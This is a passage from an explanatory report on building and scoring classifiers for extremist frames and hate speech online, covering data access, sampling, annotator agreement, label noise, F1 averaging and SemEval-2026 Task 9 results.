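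Meta offered the Content Library as a replacement for CrowdTangle, but only to academics and nonprofits (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta kills off misinformation tracking tool CrowdTangle despite pleas from researchers, journalists*). In a small survey covered by Tech Policy Press (*Researchers consider the impact of Meta's CrowdTangle shutdown*), 32 of 36 respondents feared that the closure would hinder their work. One institution expected to stop using Facebook data altogether.

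European law may restore some access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk on Article 40 of that act, which obliges platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers data. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for complying and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (Executive Digest, 2026). In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to access, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data for research* (Gardener, 2026).

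The restrictions also affect data that researchers already have. X's terms do not allow Tonneau and colleagues to republish the text of the tweets they collected, so they share tweet IDs, which others with access can use to retrieve the text. Five months after collection, 20% of the hateful tweets could no longer be retrieved because they had been deleted or Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted them.

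### Finding more positive examples

The simplest way to find more positive examples is a targeted search, but this biases the sample towards posts that contain the search terms. In the invented town from the earlier sections, a search for "vermin" would find a post that calls the hill people vermin, along with posts about mice in the school kitchen. It would miss the suggestion that somebody should disinfect the reading room after the hill people's visit. A classifier trained on the results would learn to identify dehumanisation mostly by the word "vermin".

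The choice of search words can also link extremist narratives to people who don't believe them. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) warns that search terms for abuse may overlap with the everyday language of a protected group. Gaikwad and colleagues searched for Islamic State supporters with Arabic words such as "kuffar" (unbelievers), which Muslims of many persuasions use. They searched for white supremacists with phrases such as "white genocide", which critics of the idea also use.

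*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) distinguishes two ways to use such criteria: biased sampling, which searches the platform with them directly, and boosted random sampling, which draws a random sample first and then applies them to it. Searching for swear words returns a lot of swearing, and in the three datasets the paper compares, heavier reliance on keywords went with less abuse relative to merely offensive language.

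Combining several sampling methods limits the bias of any one. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a competition on detecting sexism, used six sampling techniques to draw 10,000 posts each from Gab and Reddit. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) takes a simpler approach, adding 5,000 random comments as a control group to 15,000 chosen with an expanded word list. A random portion is worth including because it gives an estimate of true prevalence and contains some of the posts that the word list misses.

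Researchers can also use a rough first classifier to choose which posts people label, as Naseem and colleagues did for some languages with large language models. Results from Tonneau and colleagues suggest how much this can help. None of their classifiers could reliably separate hateful tweets from the rest, but when a classifier ranked all tweets by score, the top 3.2% contained about half of the hateful ones. If annotators labelled only that top slice, about 4.5% of the tweets they saw would be hateful, rather than 0.29%.

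A sample of only the highest-scoring tweets would leave out the other half of the hateful tweets, which were already hard for the first classifier to detect. A second classifier trained on this sample would probably miss the same kinds of tweets. The sample would also contain many posts that resemble hate. In the top 0.5% of scores, 38% of tweets were offensive without attacking a protected group.

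Active learning repeats this kind of selection in rounds:

1. Annotators label a small batch, and researchers train a classifier on it.
2. The classifier scores the remaining unlabelled posts.
3. Annotators label the posts it is least certain about, typically those with scores near the threshold.
4. Researchers retrain the classifier on the larger set and start again.

This avoids paying to label posts that the classifier can already handle. For a rare frame, however, the first batch may contain no positive examples. The classifier may then give every post with that frame a confidently low score, so none gets selected. It therefore makes sense to start with some targeted search.

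Active learning also tends to select posts that people find hard. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small language models on four datasets of harmful content and found that the models' uncertainty rose with disagreement among human annotators. If frame classifiers behave the same way, annotators will spend much of their time on posts where their labels are least reliable.

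All these methods make positive examples more common in the training data than on the platform, which affects the classifier's errors. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey, reports that changing the ratio of offensive to normal posts in the training data reduces either false positives or false negatives but increases the other.

### How annotators work

Annotators usually learn the codebook, label a pilot batch and discuss the results before the main labelling begins. For POLAR, Naseem and colleagues kept only paid online workers who reached a kappa of at least 0.8, a high level of agreement. For languages with few such workers, they trained native speakers. They then monitored the annotators batch by batch.

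When a frame is rare, annotators get bored and miss examples. At the prevalence Tonneau and colleagues found, a batch of 2,500 tweets would contain about seven hateful ones. They therefore hid four known positive examples in each batch of that size, and an annotator who missed any of them had to redo the whole batch.

Researchers then have to combine the annotators' judgements into one label. With three annotators, the usual rule is a majority vote, but when readers disagree about a post, its label depends largely on which annotators happen to see it. Suppose 40% of all competent readers would call a certain post dehumanising. The chance that at least two of three random annotators do so is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%.

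The alternative is adjudication, in which annotators discuss a disputed post or a senior researcher decides. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, the annotators discussed tweets without a majority label, and the first author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled as hate. This catches false alarms better than misses, because nobody rechecked tweets that none of the three annotators had labelled as hate.

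Researchers also have to protect their annotators from the material. Riabi and colleagues found the work "borderline traumatizing" for their annotators in some cases. They provided a mental health professional and followed up with debriefing interviews and detailed surveys similar to those used for post-traumatic stress. Tonneau and colleagues screened and briefed their annotators and let them withdraw at any time.

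People whose posts are collected also need protection, particularly from being identified as extremists when their posts may have been mislabelled. Naseem and colleagues replaced usernames and web addresses with placeholders. Riabi and colleagues went further and replaced real details with invented ones, except for well-known events and public figures. They release the full dataset only to researchers who request it. The substitution had little effect on performance in the main task. Macro-F1 was 0.65 in English with either the original or the altered posts, and in French it was 0.66 with the original posts and 0.65 with the altered ones.

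### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two annotators who label at random will sometimes agree by luck, and when a frame is rare they will agree nearly always, because both will nearly always say "absent". Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. In each of the two invented cases below, two annotators label 1,000 posts and disagree about 30.

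| | Common frame | Rare frame |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the frame | 485 | 5 |
| Only the first annotator marks it | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second annotator marks it | 15 | 15 |
| Neither marks it | 485 | 965 |
| Observed agreement | 970 / 1,000 = 0.97 | 970 / 1,000 = 0.97 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608 |
| Kappa | (0.97 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.94 | (0.97 − 0.9608) / 0.0392 = 0.23 |

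At least one annotator marked the rare frame in 35 posts, and the annotators agreed on only five of those. I think most people would accept the low kappa given these counts.

Tonneau and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Their annotators also marked scams, which were very rare. They agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, but the average kappa across the eight languages was only 0.25. For adult content, which was more common and easier to recognise, raw agreement was also above 97% and kappa was 0.71.

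This version, called Cohen's kappa, is for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right because, as Gaikwad and colleagues point out, a few experts may agree well and still share a bias.

### Agreement in two datasets

POLAR reports one annotator agreement figure per language. The figures range from 0.10 in German (measured with Krippendorff's alpha) and 0.13 in Burmese to 0.79 in Nepali and 0.83 in Khmer. The English figure is 0.39. There are no separate figures for the six manifestations, so a reader can't tell how well annotators agreed on dehumanisation, for example. The figures aren't strictly comparable across languages because the number of annotators per post, the agreement measure and the prevalence all vary.

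Riabi and colleagues report agreement in more detail. Following strict guidelines, the contractor labelled every post in COUNTER for its call for action, on a five-step scale, and for its radicalisation level, on a six-step scale with dehumanisation as the second-highest step. Riabi and colleagues knew little about how the contractor had applied the guidelines, so they had two linguists, native French speakers fluent in English, relabel the French posts and a sample of the English ones. The linguists' instructions left more room for personal judgement.

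| Annotators compared | French, radicalisation | French, call for action | English, radicalisation | English, call for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist 1 and linguist 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Linguist 1 and contractor | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Linguist 2 and contractor | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| All three (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Agreement was much lower in English. The linguists were not working in their native language. They also noticed that the English posts were far cruder and more violent, which may have made it hard to tell a call for action from general abuse. Fleiss' kappa also treats annotators who choose neighbouring steps on a scale as disagreeing completely.

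The two linguists differed in age, religion and ethnic background, which Riabi and colleagues hoped would capture a wider range of beliefs. But two people are too few to show whether a difference in their labels reflects background or individual habit.

The paper's most useful experiment measures how much the choice of labels affects a classifier. Riabi and colleagues took the French posts, each of which had three labels for call for action, and made three sets of reference labels from them: the contractor's labels, the majority vote, and the output of MACE, a statistical tool that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their labels accordingly. They trained the same model on each set and tested it on all three.

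| Trained on | Tested on contractor's labels | Tested on MACE labels | Tested on majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's labels | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| MACE labels | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Majority labels | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The model in the first row lost 13 to 15 points of macro-F1 when the only change was whose labels counted as correct. That drop is larger than many of the improvements papers report for new training methods.

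Riabi and colleagues also used synthetic posts to test the classifier for bias between groups of users. They wrote profiles of fictional users with an ethnicity, religion, job and so on, and had a language model without safety training write posts for each. One of their measures is the gap between the highest and lowest groups' true-positive rates or the same gap in false-positive rates, whichever is larger. In English this measure was 0.68 for ethnicity and 0.05 for gender.

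I would not read too much into that contrast, because there were two genders but eleven ethnic categories, one of which made up only 1% of the profiles. The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow with the number of groups and to vary widely when a group is small. The annotators also noticed that the generated posts sometimes relied heavily on stereotypical keywords. The test is therefore more useful for finding where bias may occur than for measuring how much there is.

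### How label errors limit a score

If annotators have mislabelled 20 posts in a test set of 1,000, the score of a classifier that gets every post right depends on how common the frame is.

If 500 posts carry the frame, the 20 labelling errors might be 10 missed posts and 10 false alarms. Scored against these labels, the perfect classifier would have 490 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its precision and recall would both be 490 / 500, so its F1 would be 0.98.

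If only 20 posts carry the frame, nearly all of the 20 random labelling errors will fall on the other 980. If all of them do, the test set lists 40 positive posts, and the perfect classifier flags 20 of them. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 (20 / 40), and its F1 is 0.67. Accuracy is 98% in both cases.

Real errors are not random. If annotators consistently make the same mistake, a classifier trained on their labels can learn it and score above the ceiling, higher than a perfect classifier would. This probably happened with COUNTER, where the model trained on the contractor's labels did best on the contractor's test set and worst on the others. A high score on rare frames can therefore mean that the classifier has learned one annotator's habits.

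### Disagreement as error and as information

Most of the procedures above treat disagreement between annotators as error, and use training, hidden test posts and adjudication to bring them closer to one correct label. This suits projects like that of Tonneau and colleagues, who wanted to know whether tweets broke a written Twitter policy.

Other researchers treat disagreement between annotators as information about the post or its readers. Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *SemEval-2026 Task 9*, a competition based on POLAR, that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity and cultural context. In one POLAR example, a writer mentions getting a tan in Bodrum, a Turkish resort, and not having to queue at the hospital. All three annotators labelled the post polarised because they recognised a complaint about privileges for immigrants. They disagreed about a post asking whether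 new citizens should have to wait ten years to vote, a question some people would ask sincerely.

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, annotators further to the right politically were more likely to choose the label "hate speech", but the correlation was weak, at about 0.14. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites an earlier finding that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even after both groups are trained.

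Annotators can also appear to disagree simply because some habitually give more labels than others. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found this pattern in a task where, as with frames, annotators could give a text several labels. One annotator had supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts, and many apparent disagreements were just blanks. In a frame dataset, an annotator who stops after the most obvious frame would lower the kappa of every secondary frame, even if they agreed with the others about what the post means.

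I think treating disagreement as information has limits. Agreement of 0.10 means the labels are little better than chance, and a majority vote among them is a poor target for a classifier, whatever the cause of the disagreement. In the competition, the best systems did noticeably worse on German and Burmese, the two languages with the lowest agreement. They also did worse on Khmer, which has the highest, so label quality can't be the whole explanation. In Khmer, 91% of posts are polarised, so non-polarised posts are the rare class.

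One compromise is to publish every annotator's labels and let users decide how to combine them. A German TikTok dataset was published this way, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses that dataset to test models on intolerant content. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tries to predict which texts people will disagree about, so that researchers can send those to more annotators. Language models could supply extra labels, but Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) found in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* that the models' labels shifted with small changes in the prompt and with the identity the prompt assigned to them.

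Even with separate labels, researchers can't tell whether a dissenting annotator saw something the others missed or clicked the wrong box. They could ask for a short written reason, or have the same person label the post again some weeks later. Either would add to labelling costs that are already high. The two linguists' work on COUNTER took twelve person-months and cost 72,000 euros, for about 3,500 posts that all three parties had labelled.

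## Scoring a classifier and why rare frames score low

Nefriana and colleagues trained their first frame classifiers on 940 hand-labelled texts and reported accuracies between 65 and 75%, which they took as a sign of how hard it is to train on sparse data. But how good those accuracies are depends on what share of the test texts carried the frame, and they don't say how they built the test for these classifiers.

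### What 65 to 75% can mean

If the test texts had the same mix of frames as the 940, a program that always answered "no" would have done very well.

| Frame | Positive examples among 940 texts | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation and demonisation | 239 | 74.6% |
| Us versus them | 204 | 78.3% |
| Victimisation | 104 | 88.9% |
| Religious | 51 | 94.6% |
| Heroic | 37 | 96.1% |
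| Legitimacy | 31 | 96.7% |
| Justification of violence | 20 | 97.9% |
| Imminent war or crisis | 18 | 98.1% |

If this reading is right, the classifiers did worse on at least seven of the eight frames than a program that always answers "no". That is unlikely, since a model trained on 18 positive and 922 negative examples easily learns to give that answer.

More probably, about half the test texts for each frame were positive, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The results for Llama-2, a language model that the team prompted as a baseline, support this. On imminent war, it had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. A model that flags practically everything has a precision equal to the share of positive examples, so about half the examples must have been positive. On such a test set, 70% accuracy is better than guessing but not by much. For example, the classifier might find 70% of the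 posts with the frame and wrongly flag 30% of the others.

A third possibility is that "accuracy" means the share of texts on which every label is right, as it sometimes does when there are several labels. If a classifier made each of eight decisions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right on only 66% of texts. But Nefriana and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each frame, so they probably didn't measure accuracy this way.

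### From recall to precision

A classifier's score on a test set where half the posts carry the frame is a poor guide to its score on a platform where 2% do. The prevalence p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f are enough to convert the test score into the platform score.

Out of N posts, pN carry the frame, and the classifier correctly flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N do not carry it, and the classifier wrongly flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

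precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Accuracy is rp + (1 − f)(1 − p). With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this equals 0.9p + 0.9(1 − p), which is 0.9 at any prevalence. The table applies both formulas to 10,000 posts.

| Prevalence | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
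| 0.29% | 26 | 997 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The last row uses the share of hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found in their random samples. The classifier is the same in every row, but its precision falls as the frame gets rarer because there are more posts without the frame for it to flag by mistake. To reach a precision of one half at 2% prevalence with the same recall, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to under 2%. The weaker classifier, with r = 0.7 and f = 0.3, would have a precision of about 0.05 at that prevalence, or one correct flag in 22.

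The calculation assumes that r and f stay the same when the mix of posts changes. They may well get worse, because everyday posts on a platform differ from the negative examples in a test set.

*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2021), a study by the British defence company QinetiQ, collected 839 quotations from 48 people on Wikiquote, including terrorists, extremists, politicians and Muslim campaigners against violence. Three raters labelled 28 of the quotations "terrorist". The classifier caught 97% of these and correctly left 95% of the rest unflagged. Because only 3.3% of the quotations were labelled "terrorist", these rates give a precision of about 0.40, or roughly 27 correct flags and 41 false alarms.

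The classifier's accuracy was about 95%, slightly below the 96.7% of a program that always answers "no". Lane and colleagues also found they could catch every terrorist quotation if they accepted a false-positive rate of 10%, or about 81 false alarms for 28 hits. They want to help analysts monitor much larger numbers of people, but if one statement in 1,000 were terrorist, the original settings would give a precision of about 2%.

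The same arithmetic can also show what a test set contained, given the scores. Nefriana and colleagues later added machine-written examples of their four rarest frames, and for imminent war they then reported an accuracy of 0.84, a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1.00 on 31 test texts. Only one set of counts fits these figures. The test set had 23 texts with the frame, all of which the classifier flagged, and eight without it, five of which it also flagged.

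The reported F1 of 0.90 is much less impressive than it looks, because flagging all 31 test texts would have scored 0.85. If the classifier wrongly flags five in eight ordinary posts and 2% of posts contain the frame, its precision would be about 0.03. Annotators had found only 18 examples of this frame, so at least five of the 23 positive test texts must have been machine-written.

The scores for the other three enlarged frames also imply test sets in which about 70% of texts were positive, while the Llama-2 scores for the same frames imply about 50%. If so, the two models were not tested on the same data, and comparing their F1 scores favors the later classifier.

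### One classifier, several averages

Researchers who detect several frames usually want a single overall score, and there are many ways to get one. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, compared 24 papers on classifying types of hate speech and found that the measures varied considerably. Some researchers score each text and average over texts, while others score each label and average over labels. For several papers, the survey's table has a question mark in place of the type of average.

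In an invented example, a test set of 1,000 posts contains 500 with a common frame and ten with a rare one. The classifier correctly flags 450 posts for the common frame, wrongly flags another 50 for it, and never flags the rare frame.

| Measure | How it is calculated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all 2,000 decisions that are right | 94.5% |
| Micro-F1 | Add up the counts for both frames, then calculate one F1 | 0.89 |
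| Weighted F1 | Average the two F1 scores, weighted by the number of positive examples | 0.88 |
| Two-class macro-F1 | For each frame, average the F1 for "present" and the F1 for "absent", then average over frames | 0.70 |
| Macro-F1 | Average the two F1 scores for "present" | 0.45 |

The F1 for "absent" treats the absence of the frame as the thing to find. For a rare frame, this F1 is nearly always close to 1, so a classifier that never detects the frame still gets about 0.5 on the two-class measure.

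Subset accuracy is the strictest measure, because it counts a text as right only if every label is right. *Klasifikasi Multi-label Teks Tweet berdasarkan Aspek Dangerous Speech* (Hadid, 2023), an Indonesian undergraduate thesis, tested five classifiers on seven aspects of speech that can lead to violence, and the best had an accuracy of 73.2%. That could be the share of individual label decisions that were right, or the share of tweets with all seven labels right, which would mean each decision was right about 96% of the time. Either way, the number can't be compared directly with the 65 to 75% from the Facebook study, although it falls in the same range.

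### SemEval-2026 Task 9

The broadest current test of a task close to frame detection is SemEval-2026 Task 9, a competition that Naseem and colleagues based on their POLAR dataset. It covers 110,656 posts in 22 languages. Participants had to detect whether a post is polarised, which kind of division it concerns (such as political or religious), and which of six manifestations of polarisation it shows, including vilification and dehumanisation. The third part covers 18 of the languages, leaving out Burmese, Italian, Polish and Russian.

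Over 1,000 people took part. Teams trained their systems on labelled posts and submitted predictions for test posts. Each team could submit at most five times, and only the last submission counted, which limited how far they could tune a system to the test set. The organisers also trained a baseline, a multilingual encoder model fine-tuned separately for each language.

The table gives the best macro-F1 for some of the languages, along with the agreement between annotators.

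| Language | Training posts | Agreement | Best score, polarised or not | Best score, six manifestations | Baseline, six manifestations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 3,563 | 0.29 or 0.70, depending on the measure | 0.820 | 0.821 | 0.771 |
| Hindi | 2,744 | 0.49 | 0.828 | 0.771 | 0.701 |
| English | 3,222 | 0.39 | 0.825 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Khmer | 6,640 | 0.83 | 0.774 | 0.437 | 0.343 |
| Odia | 2,368 | 0.46 | 0.826 | 0.330 | 0.240 |
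| Bengali | 3,333 | 0.59 | 0.863 | 0.281 | 0.258 |

Urdu was the only language in which any system scored above 0.8 on the manifestations. Naseem and colleagues write that the best score was below 0.5 in five languages, but their table shows six: Bengali, Hausa, Khmer, Odia, Persian and Telugu. The best Hausa system scored lower than the best Bengali one.

In English, the score drops from 0.825 for a yes-or-no label to 0.511 for frames, partly because the two scores are averaged differently. In Khmer, annotators judged 91% of posts to be polarised, so flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.95 for the class "polarised". Since the best Khmer system scored only 0.774, the yes-or-no score must also include the F1 for "not polarised". The score for the manifestations averages only the F1 scores for "present".

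One team's results show the size of this effect. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Macko, Debnath and Simko, 2026) describes a system built on two large language models, each fine-tuned on all the languages together. Qwen3-32B handles yes-or-no detection, and Gemma-3-27B handles the other two parts. The paper lists the system's official scores and a separate score for each label. The yes-or-no detection column is the same in both lists, which suggests that the single-label scores also use the two-class average.

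In Hausa, the system's official score for the manifestations was 0.0000, but each of the six labels scored about 0.49 in the other list. The system got both scores because it found none of the manifestations. If it flagged none of the 1,644 Hausa test posts, the label scores can also be used to calculate how many posts carried each manifestation.

| Manifestation | Two-class score for the label | Number of positive test posts that gives this score |
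|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 0.4891 | 70 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.4907 | 60 |
| Extreme language | 0.4920 | 52 |
| Vilification | 0.4966 | 22 |
| Lack of empathy | 0.4979 | 14 |
| Invalidation | 0.4994 | 4 |

For each score, some whole number of posts gives the same value to four decimal places, so the assumption is very probably right. The rarest manifestation has the highest score because a classifier that always predicts "no" is wrong least often on it.

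In English, the same team scored 0.806 on yes-or-no detection (two-class average) and 0.370 on the six manifestations (F1 for "present"). With the two-class average, its mean over the manifestations is 0.638, so more than half of the gap comes from the different measures. The F1 for "present" is more informative for someone looking for a rare frame, but comparing the two tasks requires using it for yes-or-no detection too.

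In Urdu the order is reversed, with an official score of 0.811 and a two-class average of only 0.745. The F1 for "present" exceeds the F1 for "absent" only when a system has more true positives than true negatives, so most of the manifestations in the Urdu data must be quite common. High scores are easier to get on common labels. Flagging every post gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the label's prevalence, so the F1 is 0.67 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.82 at 70%.

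Naseem and colleagues note that the highest scores were in three South Asian languages, Hindi, Nepali and Urdu, and assume that the leading teams' methods suit these languages particularly well. But Bengali, Odia and Telugu, which are also South Asian, are among the six languages with the lowest scores. Differences in how common the labels are seem to explain the scores better.

### Is the band general?

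The next table lists F1 scores for single labels from several studies, along with each label's prevalence and the F1 of a program that flags every post.

| Label and study | Prevalence | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist quotations, Lane and colleagues | 3.3% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Dehumanisation in Hausa, Macko and colleagues | 3.6% | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Motivational frame in union posts, Pera and colleagues | 15% | 0.68 | 0.26 |
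| Diagnostic frame in union posts, Pera and colleagues | 41% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Imminent war, after enlarging the data, Nefriana and colleagues | 74% | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The F1 for the terrorist quotations follows from the recall and false-positive rate above. The prevalences for the union posts are typical shares across unions, so the shares in the test set may differ somewhat.

The 65 to 75% figure comes from one study and is not typical of frame detection in general. Scores elsewhere range from 0 to 0.9, and much of that variation comes from how common the target class is in the test set. The classifier with the highest F1 in the table scores only 0.05 above the program that flags everything, while the classifier for terrorist quotations improves on that program the most.

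### Why the scores are low

A low F1 on a rare frame comes partly from how F1 is calculated. In the earlier example with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, F1 falls from 0.90 at 50% prevalence to 0.26 at 2% with the same classifier. The remaining causes affect what the classifier learns or how well researchers can measure its performance.

The most obvious reason rare frames score low is a lack of positive examples. Nefriana and colleagues used 70% of their data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, which leaves about 13 of the 18 original examples of imminent war for training. In the Hausa data, if the training posts have the same mix as the test posts, about nine of the 3,651 contained invalidation. The comparison of Bengali with Urdu also suggests that positive examples matter. The two languages have nearly the same number of training posts, and Bengali has the better yes-or-no score,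 but the best systems' scores on the manifestations were far apart. A frame classifier needs enough posts that contain the frame, and the total size of the dataset is a poor guide to how many there are.

Noisy labels are a separate problem because errors in the test labels limit the score that even a perfect classifier can expect. In the Gab Hate Corpus, one of the datasets in the survey by Bäumler and colleagues, annotators labeling calls for violence reached a kappa of 0.28, although a measure that corrects for the label's rarity put their agreement at 0.97. Tonneau and colleagues found a similar gap for scams.

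Low agreement between annotators doesn't always produce a low score, however. Annotators agreed less on Burmese than on any other language except German, where the best score was 0.761, yet the best Burmese system scored 0.891 on yes-or-no detection, the fourth-highest of the 22 languages. That score comes from the table in the SemEval overview, although the text lists Burmese among the languages with markedly weaker results. The organisers took the Burmese posts from older datasets of toxic or hateful text and relabelled them, so the polarised posts may have been easier to tell from the rest.

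Overlapping categories lower scores most when one of them is rare. Lane and colleagues first trained a classifier to sort quotations into centrist, extremist and terrorist. It recognised 97% of the terrorist quotations but put 43% of the extremist ones in the terrorist class, about 56 quotations, which is twice the number of actual terrorist quotations. When they trained a classifier only to separate terrorist quotations from all others, it made about 41 false alarms in total. A frame classifier can similarly confuse, for example, legitimacy with religious justification. If each post gets exactly one label, every such error counts twice, as a miss for one frame and a false alarm for the other.

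Sometimes the text does not contain enough information to classify it. A classifier that receives a sentence without the surrounding text can't tell who "they" are, even if this was clear to annotators who read the surrounding text. Naseem and colleagues found that annotators often needed their own social and political knowledge to interpret sarcasm and hidden meanings. Data from Lane and colleagues suggest that a single statement can reveal little about its speaker. They put each speaker in one of the three categories, and only a quarter of the quotations from speakers in the terrorist category were themselves terrorist, while 22% were centrist.

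Implied frames are hard to find for a related reason. *Beyond the Explicit* (2025), which introduces a bilingual dataset of dehumanising posts, criticises earlier work for concentrating on open insults and comparisons with animals. That work often overlooks indirect wording and mechanistic dehumanisation, the portrayal of people as machines. The paper also argues that general toxicity or hate speech classifiers are poorly suited to the task. Macko and colleagues found that dehumanisation, lack of empathy and invalidation were among the manifestations their system misclassified most.

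### How much a small test set can show

Small test sets do not make scores low, but they make them unreliable. Nefriana and colleagues list between 21 and 339 test texts per frame, with the fewest for the religious frame. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with a result. If a classifier gets x out of n texts right, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

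(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

The paper reports an accuracy of 0.93 for the religious frame, but no number of right answers out of 21 gives that score. Getting 19 right gives 0.90, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.97, and getting 20 right gives 0.95, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.99. The reported score may be an average over several runs, or the number of test texts may be wrong. The same uncertainty applies to the counts worked out above for imminent war, although those fit the published figures exactly.

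F1 is even less certain because it ignores true negatives. Suppose a test set has ten posts with a frame and ten without, and the classifier misses one post with the frame and wrongly flags one without it. Its F1 is 0.90, but that score is based on only the 11 posts that had the frame or were flagged. The interval runs from roughly 0.69 to 0.97.

An accuracy of 70% on 30 texts has a 95% confidence interval from 52 to 83%, so scores of 65 to 75% are hard to tell apart from both guessing and much better performance. The later imminent-war classifier's false-positive rate of five in eight has an interval from 31 to 86%.

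To measure a recall of 0.8 to within five percentage points, a researcher needs about 250 test posts that contain the frame. If 2% of posts contain it, the researcher has to label more than 12,000 randomly drawn posts to find that many.

### A result of 96%

Some published scores are far higher than any of these. *Dangerous Speech Classification on Twitter Using Multilabel Aspects and Structural Features* (2025) reports an accuracy of 96.3% and a macro-F1 of 95.9% on 3,254 tweets from 2019 to 2022, a period of strong political polarisation after a presidential election. Dangerous speech here means content that incites violence against particular groups, so the task is close to detecting extremist frames.

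The best model's inputs explain much of its score. Besides the text, it received "aspect features", which record whether the tweet contains dehumanisation, attacks on women or children, threats to the group's integrity, doubts about someone's loyalty to the group, or an accusation in a mirror (the claim that the other side is planning the violence one's own side would commit). Other aspect features cover social and historical context. Several of these features are effectively frames, which a frame classifier would otherwise have to find in the text.

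Two earlier theses from the same institute, Institut Teknologi Sepuluh Nopember in Indonesia, suggest a further problem. Hadid used a weighted sum of the aspects to decide which tweets were dangerous, and *Klasifikasi Multi-Label Dangerous Speech Twitter Dengan Fine-Tuning Model Pra-Terlatih IndoBERTweet* does the same. If the 2025 study also assigned its labels this way, each label would be a simple function of the inputs, and the model could reach a very high score just by learning the weights, without learning anything about the language of the tweets.

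Even if people judged independently which tweets were dangerous, anyone applying the model to new tweets would first need the aspects. Annotators would have to label them by hand, or another classifier would have to predict them, and its mistakes would carry over into the final classification. Hadid's best classifier for the same seven aspects had an accuracy of 73.2%. Alshehri (2020), in *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media*, reported a best macro-F1 of 59.6% for detecting dangerous content, well above a competitive baseline.

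## Choosing the model

When a dataset has only 18 posts about imminent war, the model's design affects how much it can learn from them. Researchers have to choose how the model turns a post into a set of labels, and whether to use a fine-tuned encoder, a fine-tuned generative model (one that writes text, such as Llama or GPT) or a generative model that works from a prompt.

### One classifier or several

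The most direct approach is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each frame, which Bäumler and colleagues call binary relevance. The classifier for imminent war, for example, is trained with posts that carry that frame as positive examples and all other posts as negative examples, even those that carry other frames. Nefriana and colleagues did this for their eight frames. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (Adam, Maier and Kogler, 2026) uses the same approach for the threat and solution frames in Austrian climate news.

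Separate classifiers for each frame are easy to maintain, because adding or redefining a frame means training only one of them. But running them all takes a lot of computation. The encoder RoBERTa-large has about 354 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so eight frames would need eight copies with about 2.8 billion parameters in total.

The alternative is a single encoder that processes the post once, with a final layer that calculates a score z for each frame. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns each score into a probability.

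Both designs normally use a loss called binary cross-entropy, a measure of error that training tries to make small. For one post and one frame, it is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if annotators found the frame in the post and 0 if they did not, and log is the natural logarithm. If the frame is present, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training minimises the average over all posts, and a shared network adds up the losses for all its frames.

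With a rare frame, a model can reduce this loss a great deal without using the text at all. Suppose it assigns the same p to every post. If n of N posts carry the frame, the average loss is

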